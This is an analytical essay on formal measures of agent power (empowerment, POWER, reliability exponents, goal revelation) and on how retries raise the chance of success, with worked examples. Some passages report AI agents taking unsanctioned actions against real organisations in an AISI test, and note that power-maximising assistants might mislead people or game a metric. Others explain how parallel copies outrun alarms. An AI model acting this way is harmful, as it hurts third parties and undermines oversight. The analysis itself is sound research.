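Mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), is the variety of outcomes minus the variety that comes from chance. An agent that maximises its empowerment should therefore seek places with many options and avoid places where its actions have unpredictable results. Experiments support both predictions, though fewer test the second.

Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum, a bicycle and an acrobot, which resembles a gymnast swinging from a bar. At each moment the program took the action leading to the state with the highest empowerment over the next three to five actions. Without a stated goal, it swung the pendulum upright and balanced it, kept the bicycle up from a wide range of starting positions, and brought the acrobot into a handstand. For the handstand, the researchers had to add a specially designed balancing action to the program's options.

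Jung and colleagues added the same amount of noise in every state, so these agents were avoiding falls rather than noisier regions. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment because every action then has the same result. Too little noise was almost as bad as none, and too much made the effects of different actions hard to distinguish. Capacity needs no reliability threshold, but this way of applying it required a suitable noise level, which Jung and colleagues had to find for each task by trial and error.

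*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani) provides the clearest test of noise avoidance. Two disc-shaped agents moved on a flat surface and could bounce off each other. The first chose how sharply to turn at each step, and its empowerment was the channel capacity from four such choices to its final position and speed. The second turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first could predict, or was fixed in place.

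The first agent's empowerment at each starting point was estimated by simulating 625 action sequences ten times each. A possible collision with the randomly turning agent reduced empowerment substantially, while one with the predictable agent or the fixed obstacle reduced it much less. The first agent then chose whichever action led to the highest empowerment. It ran into the predictable agent from most starting points, but only three of its paths ended in a collision when the other agent turned at random.

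Collisions did no damage in this world, so the agent's only reason to avoid them was the loss of control. Salge and colleagues note that the result depends on the agent's model of the world. An agent that learned to predict its neighbour would have less reason to keep away. But empowerment calculated over a short horizon could discourage the contact that would make the neighbour predictable.

Agents that seek varied futures treat noise in the opposite way. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, rewarded simulated agents at every step with

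α × (entropy of the agent's choice of action) + β × (entropy of the next state, given that action).

The second term is the randomness that remains once the action is known, which empowerment subtracts. When β is above zero, this agent receives a bonus of 9.97β for every draw in the lottery case, where its empowerment is zero.

One test used a grid of four rooms with food in each. In one room, the agent jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. Agents with a larger β spent more time in this room, while agents that gave more weight to the future spent less, because they could not reliably reach food there and would eventually starve.

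In a second test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart whose motor sometimes failed to respond on the right half of the track. With β = 0, the agent spent less time on that side as failures became more common. With β = 1, its time there first rose and then fell, so it was drawn to a moderately unreliable motor. Agents of this kind therefore need not be attracted to noise, but only the risk of starving or dropping the pole limits that attraction.

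Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared empowerment-seeking and variety-seeking agents only in the ordinary versions of both worlds, not in the noisy room or on the unreliable track. The agent seeking empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and it kept the pole close to upright. The agent seeking variety roamed through all four rooms and swung the pole from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard the first agent's lack of variety as a drawback. It is one in a theory of playful or exploratory behaviour, but not in a measure of power, which concerns what an agent could do, not how much of it the agent does.

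*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) observes that researchers have done comparatively little work on how such motivations relate. The difference between them matters most when one agent acts on behalf of another. In a further experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent could open or close a fence around a pet. With β = 0 it left the fence open about half the time, and with β = 1 almost always. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the pet chose every move at random, so the agent was responding to the pet's unpredictability and would have had the same reason to open the fence for a ball blowing in the wind.

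## Adding up success probabilities across goals

Noise lowers an agent's channel capacity only if it makes the agent's action harder to infer from the outcome. Suppose an agent can toss one of two fair coins, one with the letters A and B on its faces and the other with C and D. The agent cannot count on getting any particular letter, because none has an attainment probability above one half. But anyone who sees the letter can tell which coin the agent tossed, so the capacity is 1 bit, the same as for a choice between two certain outcomes.

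The same thing can happen with more outcomes. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are split into two halves. The agent chooses a half, and one outcome is then drawn from it at random. The capacity is log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 500 = 1 bit, but the agent cannot give any single outcome a probability above 0.2%. In the lottery case, where the capacity is zero, each outcome has a probability of 0.1%.

Whether 1 bit is the right score depends on which differences between outcomes matter. Suppose the 1,000 outcomes are the seats on two trains. A passenger chooses the train, but a computer assigns the seat at random. If the trains go to different cities and the seat doesn't matter, the passenger can reliably choose between two outcomes, and 1 bit is correct. If the passenger needs one particular seat, they have very little control over whether they get it.

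The capacity is 1 bit whether the modeller describes the outcomes as trains or as seats. Random detail adds the same amount to H(S) and H(S | A), so it cancels in the difference between them. This is often an advantage, because a random pattern of dust on the floor increases the outcome count but not the capacity. But it also means that capacity cannot reflect the need for a particular seat, because its definition does not include what the agent might want.

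### Averaging over possible rewards

Turner and colleagues bring goals in through a measure they call POWER. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. For each reward function *R*, they take the best expected total reward that any policy achieves from the present state, V*(*s*), with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. They then average over a probability distribution of reward functions:

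POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For an agent that acts once and then stays in the resulting outcome, the formula reduces to the average, over reward functions, of the best available value of

the sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* | action) × *R*(*o*).

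Each outcome therefore counts in proportion to its probability. If the rewards are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent with the two coins scores 0.617, compared with 0.667 for a choice between two certain outcomes and 0.5 for no choice. Each coin's value is the average of two rewards, and averages vary less than single rewards, so picking the better coin gains less than picking the better outcome. The agent that chooses which half of the 1,000 outcomes to draw from scores only 0.507.

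POWER also depends on the states an agent passes through before the final one. Turner and colleagues compare two starting states from which an agent passes through an intermediate state and later reaches a final one. The agent can choose the intermediate and final states independently from only one of the starting states. Empowerment is the same for both starting states over any number of steps, but POWER is higher for the one that allows independent choices.

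POWER and capacity can rank agents in opposite orders even for a single action. The noisy selector has a POWER of 0.76 and three perfectly reliable switches have 0.75, but the switches have the higher capacity. Ji and colleagues prove that the two kinds of measure remain related when there are finitely many states and the rewards are independent and follow a suitable bell curve. The average best reward is then at least a fixed multiple of the information that the agent's choice of skill carries about the later state.

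They also give an example of a reversal. One agent can choose between two certain targets, and another can aim at any of three targets and hits the one it aims at 77% of the time. The first has a capacity of 1 bit and the second about 0.57 bits, but the second has the higher average best reward, 0.95 against 0.80. This example is weaker than it looks, because their rewards have a variance of 2 with two targets and 3 with three. With the same variance for both agents, the first has a slightly higher average best reward, 0.564 against 0.550. The noisy selector and the three switches still rank in opposite orders when the variance is the same.

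POWER's main weakness is that it depends on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution that rewards only one state gives the maximum POWER to an agent in that state, even if the agent can never do anything again. They therefore compare states under every rearrangement of the rewards. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER under most rearrangements. This works well for comparing three switches with two, but it cannot compare three switches with the noisy selector, because neither set of options contains a copy of the other.

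### Heitzig and Potham's axioms

In their measure of human power, Heitzig and Potham use goals that a person either attains or does not. Each goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in Paris. The person's capability to attain a goal is

- 1 if the goal already holds,
- 0 if the process has ended without it, and
- otherwise γ times the average capability at the next step.

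This is discounted reachability for a set of states, calculated from the model of the person's behaviour instead of the best policy.

Seven axioms determine how to combine the capabilities into one number:

1. **Neutrality.** The names of the goals make no difference.
2. **Monotonicity.** Power rises smoothly with the capability for each goal.
3. **Independence.** If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is does not affect which situation ranks higher.
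4. **Unreachable goals.** Adding a goal with zero capability changes nothing.
5. **Reliability preference.** Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
6. **Delay invariance.** Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor does not change the ranking of situations.
7. **Additivity.** A person's power over two unrelated situations together is the sum of their power over each.

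The first three axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum in which each capability *C* contributes *f*(*C*). The fourth implies that *f*(0) = 0.

The fifth axiom requires *f* to curve upwards. Suppose a person has capabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for two goals, and 0.1 moves from the first to the second, leaving 0.3 and 0.7. If *f*(*C*) = *C*, the sum stays at 1, so the change does not raise power. If *f*(*C*) = *C*², the sum rises from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, as the axiom requires.

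Delay invariance then leaves only powers of *C*. Logarithms and negative powers would also keep the ranking unchanged, but they have no finite value for an unreachable goal. A power of *C* curves upwards only if its exponent is above 1. Additivity finally requires a logarithm outside the sum, which gives

power = log₂ of the sum over all goals of *C*^ζ, with ζ above 1.

The exponent ζ is the reliability exponent.

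The derivation is sound, but the fifth axiom concerns capability rather than probability. Heitzig and Potham give six further axioms for capability, which do not fix how it rises with the probability of success. They use the plain discounted probability because it is the simplest form, and call this a pragmatic choice. For a single action, their axioms would also allow a capability proportional to the square root of the probability. An exponent of 2 would then cancel the square root, and a choice between two coin tosses would score the same as a choice between two certain outcomes. Their preference for certain outcomes therefore depends on the pragmatic choice as well as the axioms.

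### The examples at exponents of 1 and 2

The table treats each outcome as one goal and ignores discounting. The long shot succeeds with probability 0.01.

| Case | Capacity (bits) | Exponent 1 (bits) | Exponent 2 (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Four-switch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | −9.97 | 0.500 |
| Noisy selector | 1.37 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 0.760 |
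| Long-shot | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Two coins | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.617 |
| Choice of half | 1 | 1 | −7.97 | 0.507 |

At an exponent of 1, the measure is the logarithm of the sum of the success probabilities. The two coins have four goals with a capability of 1/2 each, so the sum is 2 and the score is 1 bit, the same as their capacity. Two certain outcomes also score 1 bit, so including goals is not enough to distinguish them from the coins. At an exponent of 2, each of the four goals contributes only 1/4, so the sum falls to 1 and the score is 0 bits.

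A negative score means the sum is below 1. In the lottery case, the sum at an exponent of 2 is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001, which gives −9.97 bits. That is far below the 0 bits for one certain outcome, although the agent has no influence in either case.

For a fully rational person whose goals are single outcomes, Heitzig and Potham prove that the score is never below a version of capacity with an extra penalty for unpredictability:

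the maximum, over the frequencies of the actions, of I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A).

With an exponent of 1, the formula gives ordinary capacity. With an exponent of 2, it subtracts from that capacity all the uncertainty that remains after the agent acts. The two coins get 1 − 1 = 0 bits, the choice of half gets 1 − 8.97 = −7.97, and the lottery gets 0 − 9.97 = −9.97, which match the scores in the table.

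The noisy selector has a penalised capacity of only 1.37 − 0.63 ≈ 0.75 bits, well below its 1.70. The penalised capacity depends on how the selector's errors are distributed, whereas the sum depends only on the 90% success rate. If each action's errors all led to a single wrong outcome, different for each action, the penalised capacity would rise to 1.06 bits and the sum would not change.

### The case for an exponent of 2

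The axioms allow any exponent above 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 mainly from symmetry. Suppose there are *k* goals, one for each possible outcome. A person who can bring about any of them for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power at every exponent. If one outcome will happen whatever the person does, the score is 0, which they interpret as neither the person nor nature having any power. If the outcome is a uniform random draw, the score is

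log₂(*k* × (1/*k*)^ζ) = (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*.

They interpret the random draw as nature having all the power, so they want the draw's score to be as far below zero as the score for full control is above zero, which requires ζ = 2.

The argument for an exponent of 2 has a gap because it omits a requirement that Heitzig and Potham impose elsewhere. They require the goals to cover every state, including the present one. The person has then already attained at least one goal, which contributes 1 to the sum, so the score can never be negative and the symmetry disappears at every exponent.

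It is also doubtful that a measure of a person's power should include the idea that nature has power. Suppose a person has four working switches, and an unrelated lottery takes place in the next room. If every goal specifies both a switch outcome and a lottery result, the person's score at an exponent of 2 is 2 − 9.97 = −7.97 bits. An AI system that maximised this score could gain almost 10 bits by fixing the lottery's result in advance, even though this would not let the person do anything new. POWER has no such penalty and gives the lottery the same score as a single certain outcome.

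Their other two reasons are that an exponent of 2 gives the penalised capacity a particularly simple form and makes the sum closely related to a known quantity called collision entropy. These properties make the exponent convenient but do not show that it measures power correctly.

An experiment in their 2025 version does not settle the matter either. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to increase a person's power, measured with an exponent of 2, without telling it which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way so the person could pass. This is encouraging for the general approach, but the largest gains came from giving the person access to squares that had been out of reach, which would raise the score at any positive exponent.

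### How many options to offer a fallible person

Heitzig and Potham calculate the best menu size for a person who sometimes picks the wrong option. Suppose the menu has *k* options, each leading to a different outcome. In a standard model of imperfect choice, the person picks the one they want with probability

e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1).

The parameter β measures how accurately they choose. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. Multiplying *k* by this probability raised to the power ζ gives the effective number of goals, which is largest at

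*k* = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and an exponent of 2, the best menu has 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 4.77 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 5.28 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 2.84 |

An assistant that maximised capacity would offer as many options as possible, because capacity does not account for the person's mistakes. The effective number also keeps rising with the size of the menu when the exponent is 1, so the limit exists only if the exponent is above 1.

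Even with an exponent of 2, the person picks the wrong option almost half the time from the best menu. With an exponent of ζ, their success rate at the best menu size is slightly above (ζ − 1)/ζ, so a designer who wants a success rate of about 90% needs an exponent of about 10. An exponent of 2 heavily penalizes outcomes that stay random whatever the person does, but only lightly penalizes mistakes that come with having more options.

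Modeling a person's mistakes can also justify asking for confirmation. In another example, a person wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Each question takes one step, and γ is 0.99. If the assistant acts on the first command, the person's capability is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the two answers differ, the capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay and restarts outweigh the gain in accuracy.

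### From attaining goals to capacity

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected this measure to capacity through a quantity they call goal revelation. It is the information, in bits, that an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. They proved that

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ capacity.

Their capacity covers the whole course of events, not just the final state, and lets the person react to what they see.

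The floor comes from Fano's inequality, in the same way as the minimum capacity for a given threshold count. Suppose the person has *I* bits of power and is equally likely to have any of *N* goals, no two of which the same course of events can satisfy. An observer's guess at the goal is then wrong with probability at most *e* = 1 − 2^*I*/*N*, so the goal revelation is at least

log₂ *N* − h(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1).

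For the noisy selector with an exponent of 1, *e* is 0.1 and all four quantities equal 1.37 bits. With an exponent of 2, the floor falls to about 1.00 bit, because squaring the success rates understates the guess's accuracy.

People who can attain many of their goals must therefore have substantial capacity, but high capacity does not ensure that they can attain any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. An assistant can either open the way to the rooms or activate a board with seven on-off switches unrelated to the person's goals.

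- With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each step. That gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but no room is reachable.
- With the rooms open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, and every goal is attainable with certainty.

An assistant that maximised the person's capacity would choose the board. It would do so even if only final states counted, because the person could then produce 64 patterns of switches (6 bits), compared with five final positions (2.32 bits). Similarly, Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have arbitrarily high capacity and still gain nothing on average if the rewards vary only in ways that it cannot affect.

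Goal revelation has a different flaw, which is that it can stay high even when a person never attains their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface for two goals that delivers the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. If the connections are swapped, so that pursuing either goal can only deliver the other, an observer still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person never attains it. The floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0 because it depends on success.

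This example assumes the person does not adapt. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. The swap leaves the person's influence over the result intact, but they no longer know how to use the interface.

### Comparing success with chance

A second floor works when goals overlap, and it needs only two averages from records of how people use a system. One is the proportion of attempts in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, P. The other is the proportion of all the listed goals that a typical attempt satisfies, intended or not, which is the success rate that chance alone would give, Q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the goal revelation is at least

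P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

Suppose a system's users have ten possible goals between them. They achieve the one they are pursuing 80% of the time, and an average attempt satisfies two of the ten, so Q is 0.2. The floor is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. At the pedestrian crossing where a timer triggers the signal regardless, suppose half the pedestrians want the signal within two minutes and half want it not to come in that time. Half of them get what they want, and chance alone would also satisfy half, so the floor is 0 bits.

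The formula ignores the direction of the difference. If the users of the ten-goal system never attained the goal they were pursuing, the floor would still be 0.32 bits, because consistent failure also provides information about the goal. Anyone using the formula to check whether people are keeping their power therefore needs to check that P is above Q. They also need to know which goal each person was pursuing, which ordinary usage records may not include. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig recommend using the floor to monitor a system but not to train it, because rewarding a system based on this measurement could lead it to distort the measurement.

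### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the swapped interface are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random states, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each action had its own randomly chosen probabilities of leading to them. Every outcome was a goal, and the person always took the best action for their goal. The exponent was 1.

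The average capacity was 0.585 bits, the average goal revelation 0.497 and the average floor 0.274. The table shows how the measures ranked the 50 states within an environment. The floor and Heitzig and Potham's measure give the same ranking here, because one rises with the other.

| Measures | Pairs of states ranked the same way | Same state ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and goal revelation | 88% | 57.8% |
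| Goal revelation and floor | 81% | 41.8% |
| Capacity and floor | 79% | Not reported |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip greatly understates how often the measures agree on the best state, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. When the measures disagree, the difference is usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above about 96% of the others in goal revelation.

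Agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation had no outcomes irrelevant to the person's goals and no swapped connections, the features that make the measures disagree in the artificial examples. Because the exponent was 1, the simulation also did not test how much a preference for reliability changes the ranking.

### Which goals to include

The open rooms have a higher sum than the switch board only because the listed goals are rooms rather than switch patterns. If every final state were a goal, the board would score 64 and the rooms 5. The scores therefore depend as much on the choice of goals as on the formula.

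Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can distort the result if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. If the list had fifty entries for kinds of tea and one for leaving the building, a locked-in person with a well-stocked kitchen would count as very powerful. They suggest making every possible state a goal instead, so that nobody has to draw up a list. In the 2025 version, however, they had argued against using single final states as goals, because these seemed too specific and the results would behave badly when somebody refined the model.

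If the goals are trains, the train passenger has 1 bit of power at any exponent. If the goals are seats, the passenger still has 1 bit at an exponent of 1, but −7.97 bits at an exponent of 2. In general, splitting every outcome into *m* equally likely variants lowers the score by (ζ − 1) log₂ *m* bits. The exponent that distinguishes the two coins from two certain outcomes therefore also makes the score depend on irrelevant random detail.

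Including broad goals as well as narrow ones helps. If any combination of outcomes can be a goal, such as "A or B" or "anything but D", then four outcomes give 15 goals. The table shows the scores at an exponent of 2.

| What the person can do | Single outcomes as goals (bits) | All 15 combinations as goals (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one coin toss happens regardless | −1 | 2.58 |
| Nothing: one outcome is certain | 0 | 3.00 |
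| Choose between two coins | 0 | 3.17 |
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 1 | 3.58 |

When each goal is a single outcome, a choice between two coins scores no higher than having no choice. Counting every combination of outcomes as a goal corrects this, and the choice then scores between having no choice and having a choice between two certain outcomes. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra outcome, so this method is practical only for small problems.

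Another option is to weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a compromise between an assistant that ignores what people want and one that tries to learn it. It would give the fifty teas less weight, but it would also bring back the guesses about people's wishes that their approach is meant to avoid.

### Relying on a model of the person

Suppose an assistant choosing a menu size thinks a person's accuracy parameter β is 2 when it is really 3. It will offer about 6 options instead of 19, which reduces the person's effective number of goals from 5.28 to 3.85. If the assistant thinks β is 4, it will offer about 54 options, and the effective number will fall to 4.08. Both errors leave the person with less power, and the assistant will not detect either of them from its own calculations.

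Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, which would lead to wishful thinking about how much power people have. They also point out that an assistant might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them coordinate and so attain more of their goals.

Leaving out human limits is also unsafe, because POWER depends on what an agent knows. In an example from Turner and colleagues with five final states and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 if the agent knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

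### Whether favouring reliability undervalues breadth

Suppose one person can aim at any of ten careers and enters the chosen one 60% of the time, otherwise ending up in one of the other nine at random. Another person can choose any of four careers and is certain to enter it. With an exponent of 1, the first person is more powerful, with 6 effective goals to the second's 4. With an exponent of 2, the first person's total falls to 3.6 while the second's stays at 4, so the second is more powerful.

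An exponent of 1 has a simple justification here. If a person's goal is equally likely to be any of the ten careers, and no other career will do, the first person achieves it with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The sum at an exponent of 1 is this probability multiplied by the number of goals. From this point of view, any higher exponent undervalues breadth, and an exponent of 2 ranks the second person above the first even though the second is less likely to succeed.

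But most people would accept some second choices. POWER allows for this because every outcome has some value. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, it ranks the person with four certain careers higher, by 0.80 to 0.73. It also ranks the noisy selector above three perfect switches. The sum gives the same two rankings as POWER when the exponent is between about 1.8 and 2.7. This range includes 2, which supports that exponent better than the symmetry argument does, although a different distribution of rewards could give a different range.

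Needing a result more than once is another reason to favour reliability. If attempts are independent, the probability of succeeding twice in a row is the square of the probability of succeeding once. An exponent of 2 therefore suits a person who needs the same result both today and tomorrow, and 1 is enough for someone who needs it once.

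## When a small chance of success still counts as power

An agent that needs a result only once, and can keep trying until it gets it, can manage with very unreliable options, though one that needs the same result twice has a reason to favour reliable ones. Suppose a prison gate fails to lock one night in a hundred, at random. A prisoner who tries it on a single night will almost certainly find it locked, but one who tries it every night for ten months will very probably get out. A measure of power that rounded the 1% chance down to zero would badly understate the second prisoner's ability to escape.

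### How retries add up

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01, this passes 50% after 69 tries and 95% after 299.

| Chance per try | Tries needed for 50% | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
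| One in a million | About 693,000 | About 3 million |

For small *p*, the agent needs about 0.7/*p* tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once and about 3/*p* for a 95% chance. Enough tries make success likely for any *p* above zero, but no number of tries helps if *p* is zero. This is the best argument for the outcome count, which includes every outcome with a probability above zero and excludes the rest.

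Many copies acting at once have the same effect as retries. If 69 copies of a program each have an independent 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds half the time, and this takes no longer than a single try.

### When retries stop helping

The prisoner's situation is unusually favourable for retrying. The fault has a new chance of occurring each night, an open gate is obvious, pushing a locked one does no damage and attracts no attention, and each try takes almost no effort. Retries help much less when any of these conditions fails.

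Failures often share a cause, which limits how much retrying helps. Suppose a caretaker's key has a 1% chance of opening a randomly chosen lock in a building on the first turn. If this is because every lock is stiff and each turn has a 1% chance of opening it, 69 turns will open the lock about half the time. But if the key fits only 1% of the locks, the chance stays at 1% however many times the caretaker turns it. If the key fits 2% of the locks and each turn has a 50% chance of opening those, more turns raise the chance from 1% toward, but never above, 2%. In general, if there is a probability *s* that something blocks every try, retries cannot raise the chance of success above 1 − *s*.

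AI systems show this pattern too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes software tests in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each task six times. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50%, it succeeded on about half of all tries. If every try at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, six tries would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. Because the agent always failed on about a third of the tasks, six tries produced at least one success on only about 66%.

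But after only a handful of failures, testers can't tell a small chance of success from none. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing six tries in a row. To rule out a 1% chance of success with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 straight failures, the same number of tries that gives the prisoner a 95% chance of escape.

Tries that depend on one another can also help the agent. Someone with a ring of 100 keys, one of which fits, has a 50% chance of finding the right key within 50 tries and is certain to find it within 100, because each failure rules out a key. Copies of the agent trying keys at the same time get this benefit only if they divide the keys beforehand.

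An agent must also recognise success when it happens. Suppose a prospector finds gold in 1% of pans and fool's gold in 4%, cannot tell them apart, and stops at the first find. The prospector ends up with real gold only 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the time, however many pans are available. AI test results also include false successes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

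Some failures end the attempt for good. An alarm can cap the number of tries, just as a trap can cap an agent's chance of ever reaching an outcome. A thief guessing a four-digit PIN is certain to get in within 10,000 tries, but if the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, the chance is 0.03%. The block removes nearly all of the thief's power without making any single guess harder. An alarm is less effective against copies acting at once, because all 69 may try before anyone responds to the first failure.

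Finally, the agent needs enough money and time to make the attempts. Most people can afford 69 attempts at £1 each, but nobody can make 69 attempts at something that takes ten years.

### Small chances of large harms

Someone guarding against a disaster multiplies its probability by the harm it would do. Suppose a contractor with access to a dam's controls could cause a flood with probability 0.01, and the flood would cost £500 million. The expected loss is £5 million, so a safeguard that removes the risk for £1 million is worth buying. A threshold count with a threshold above 0.01 would assign the contractor no power to cause a flood, so someone relying on it would see no reason to buy the safeguard.

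Most of the other measures also misstate this risk. The table shows how much the gamble in the long-shot case adds to each measure when *p* = 0.01.

| Measure | What a 1% chance adds |
|---|---|
| Outcome count | 1 |
| Probability sum | 0.01 |
| Effective number of outcomes from capacity | 0.0037 |
| Sum with a reliability exponent of 2 | 0.0001 |
| Threshold count at 0.5 | 0 |

Only the probability sum weights the chance correctly for calculating an expected loss. An exponent of 2 understates the chance by a factor of 100, and the outcome count overstates it by the same factor. Overstating is the safer mistake with a single risk, but a guard with a limited budget has to choose among risks and cannot use the outcome count to rank them.

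Infrequent outcomes have already mattered in tests of AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of these runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and AISI declared a security incident. One model took 17 of these actions, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular model. The rate might also have been higher if the agents had set out to cause harm rather than to solve the challenge.

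### Why verification bounds the highest probability

A guard usually doesn't know which policy an agent will follow. Engineers who verify a system therefore bound the highest probability of reaching a bad state under any policy. If that maximum is 0.001, the probability is at most 0.001 whether the agent is hostile, faulty or unlucky, so the engineers don't have to predict its intentions.

The bound has to apply to the combined probability of all the bad states. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 outcomes in the lottery case are disasters. Each has a probability of 0.1%, so the chance that one of them happens is 50%. A verifier who checked each disaster separately against a limit of 0.1% would approve the lottery.

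The bound also needs a time limit, because an independent 0.1% chance of disaster each day becomes a 31% chance of at least one disaster in a year.

### Protecting a person's options

A fire exit that opens one time in a hundred has the same success rate as the prison gate, but a fire may leave the residents time for only one try. In that case, the exit is little better than no exit at all, yet a measure based on possible outcomes would still count escaping through it as within the residents' power.

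For a governor, the more dangerous error is underestimating what a prisoner can do, because the prisoner may escape. An inspector has more to fear from overestimating what residents can do, which may leave them trapped. That risk is a good reason to favour reliability when measuring human power, though the same preference would mislead someone guarding a prisoner.

Dependable options also matter because people plan around them. An employee with a guaranteed job offer elsewhere can refuse an unreasonable demand, while one with a 1% chance of another job usually can't. That small chance still has some value, especially to someone who can apply many times. If each application had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 applications would give about a 50% chance of at least one offer. But applications take time, and employers often reject a candidate for the same reason, so the real chance may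 be much lower.

### Success in any try and in every try

Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice when they run a task several times. They can report the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds (usually written pass@*k*) or the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^*k*). τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers, introduced the second score for agents. Reliability matters in customer service because an agent that handles a refund correctly on only one attempt in eight would fail most customers.

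For independent tries with success rate *p*, the two scores are 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and *p*ᵏ. They can be far apart.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 8 tries | Success in all 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | Nearly 0% |
| 10% | 57% | Nearly 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 92% |

An agent with a 25% chance of success per try has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but it would need a 98.7% chance per try to have the same chance of succeeding all eight times.

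Published results often use different scores for different sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set at least once. It also reports that the model's average success rate on another set was 59%, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score counts the challenges the model could solve with retries, but doesn't measure how many it could solve dependably.

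An average success rate doesn't determine either score. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. If its success rate was 73% on every challenge and the runs were independent, it had a 99.9% chance of solving a given challenge at least once in five runs and a 21% chance of solving it every time. If it instead always solved 73% of the challenges and never solved the rest, both figures would be 73%. So when failures share a cause, retrying helps less, but success on every run can be more common.

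When a model never fails, the two scores agree. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run of AISI's hardest hacking test, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. If the runs are independent, 12 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 78%. They don't establish 99% reliability, since a model with a 90% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row 28% of the time.

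### Task lengths at different success rates

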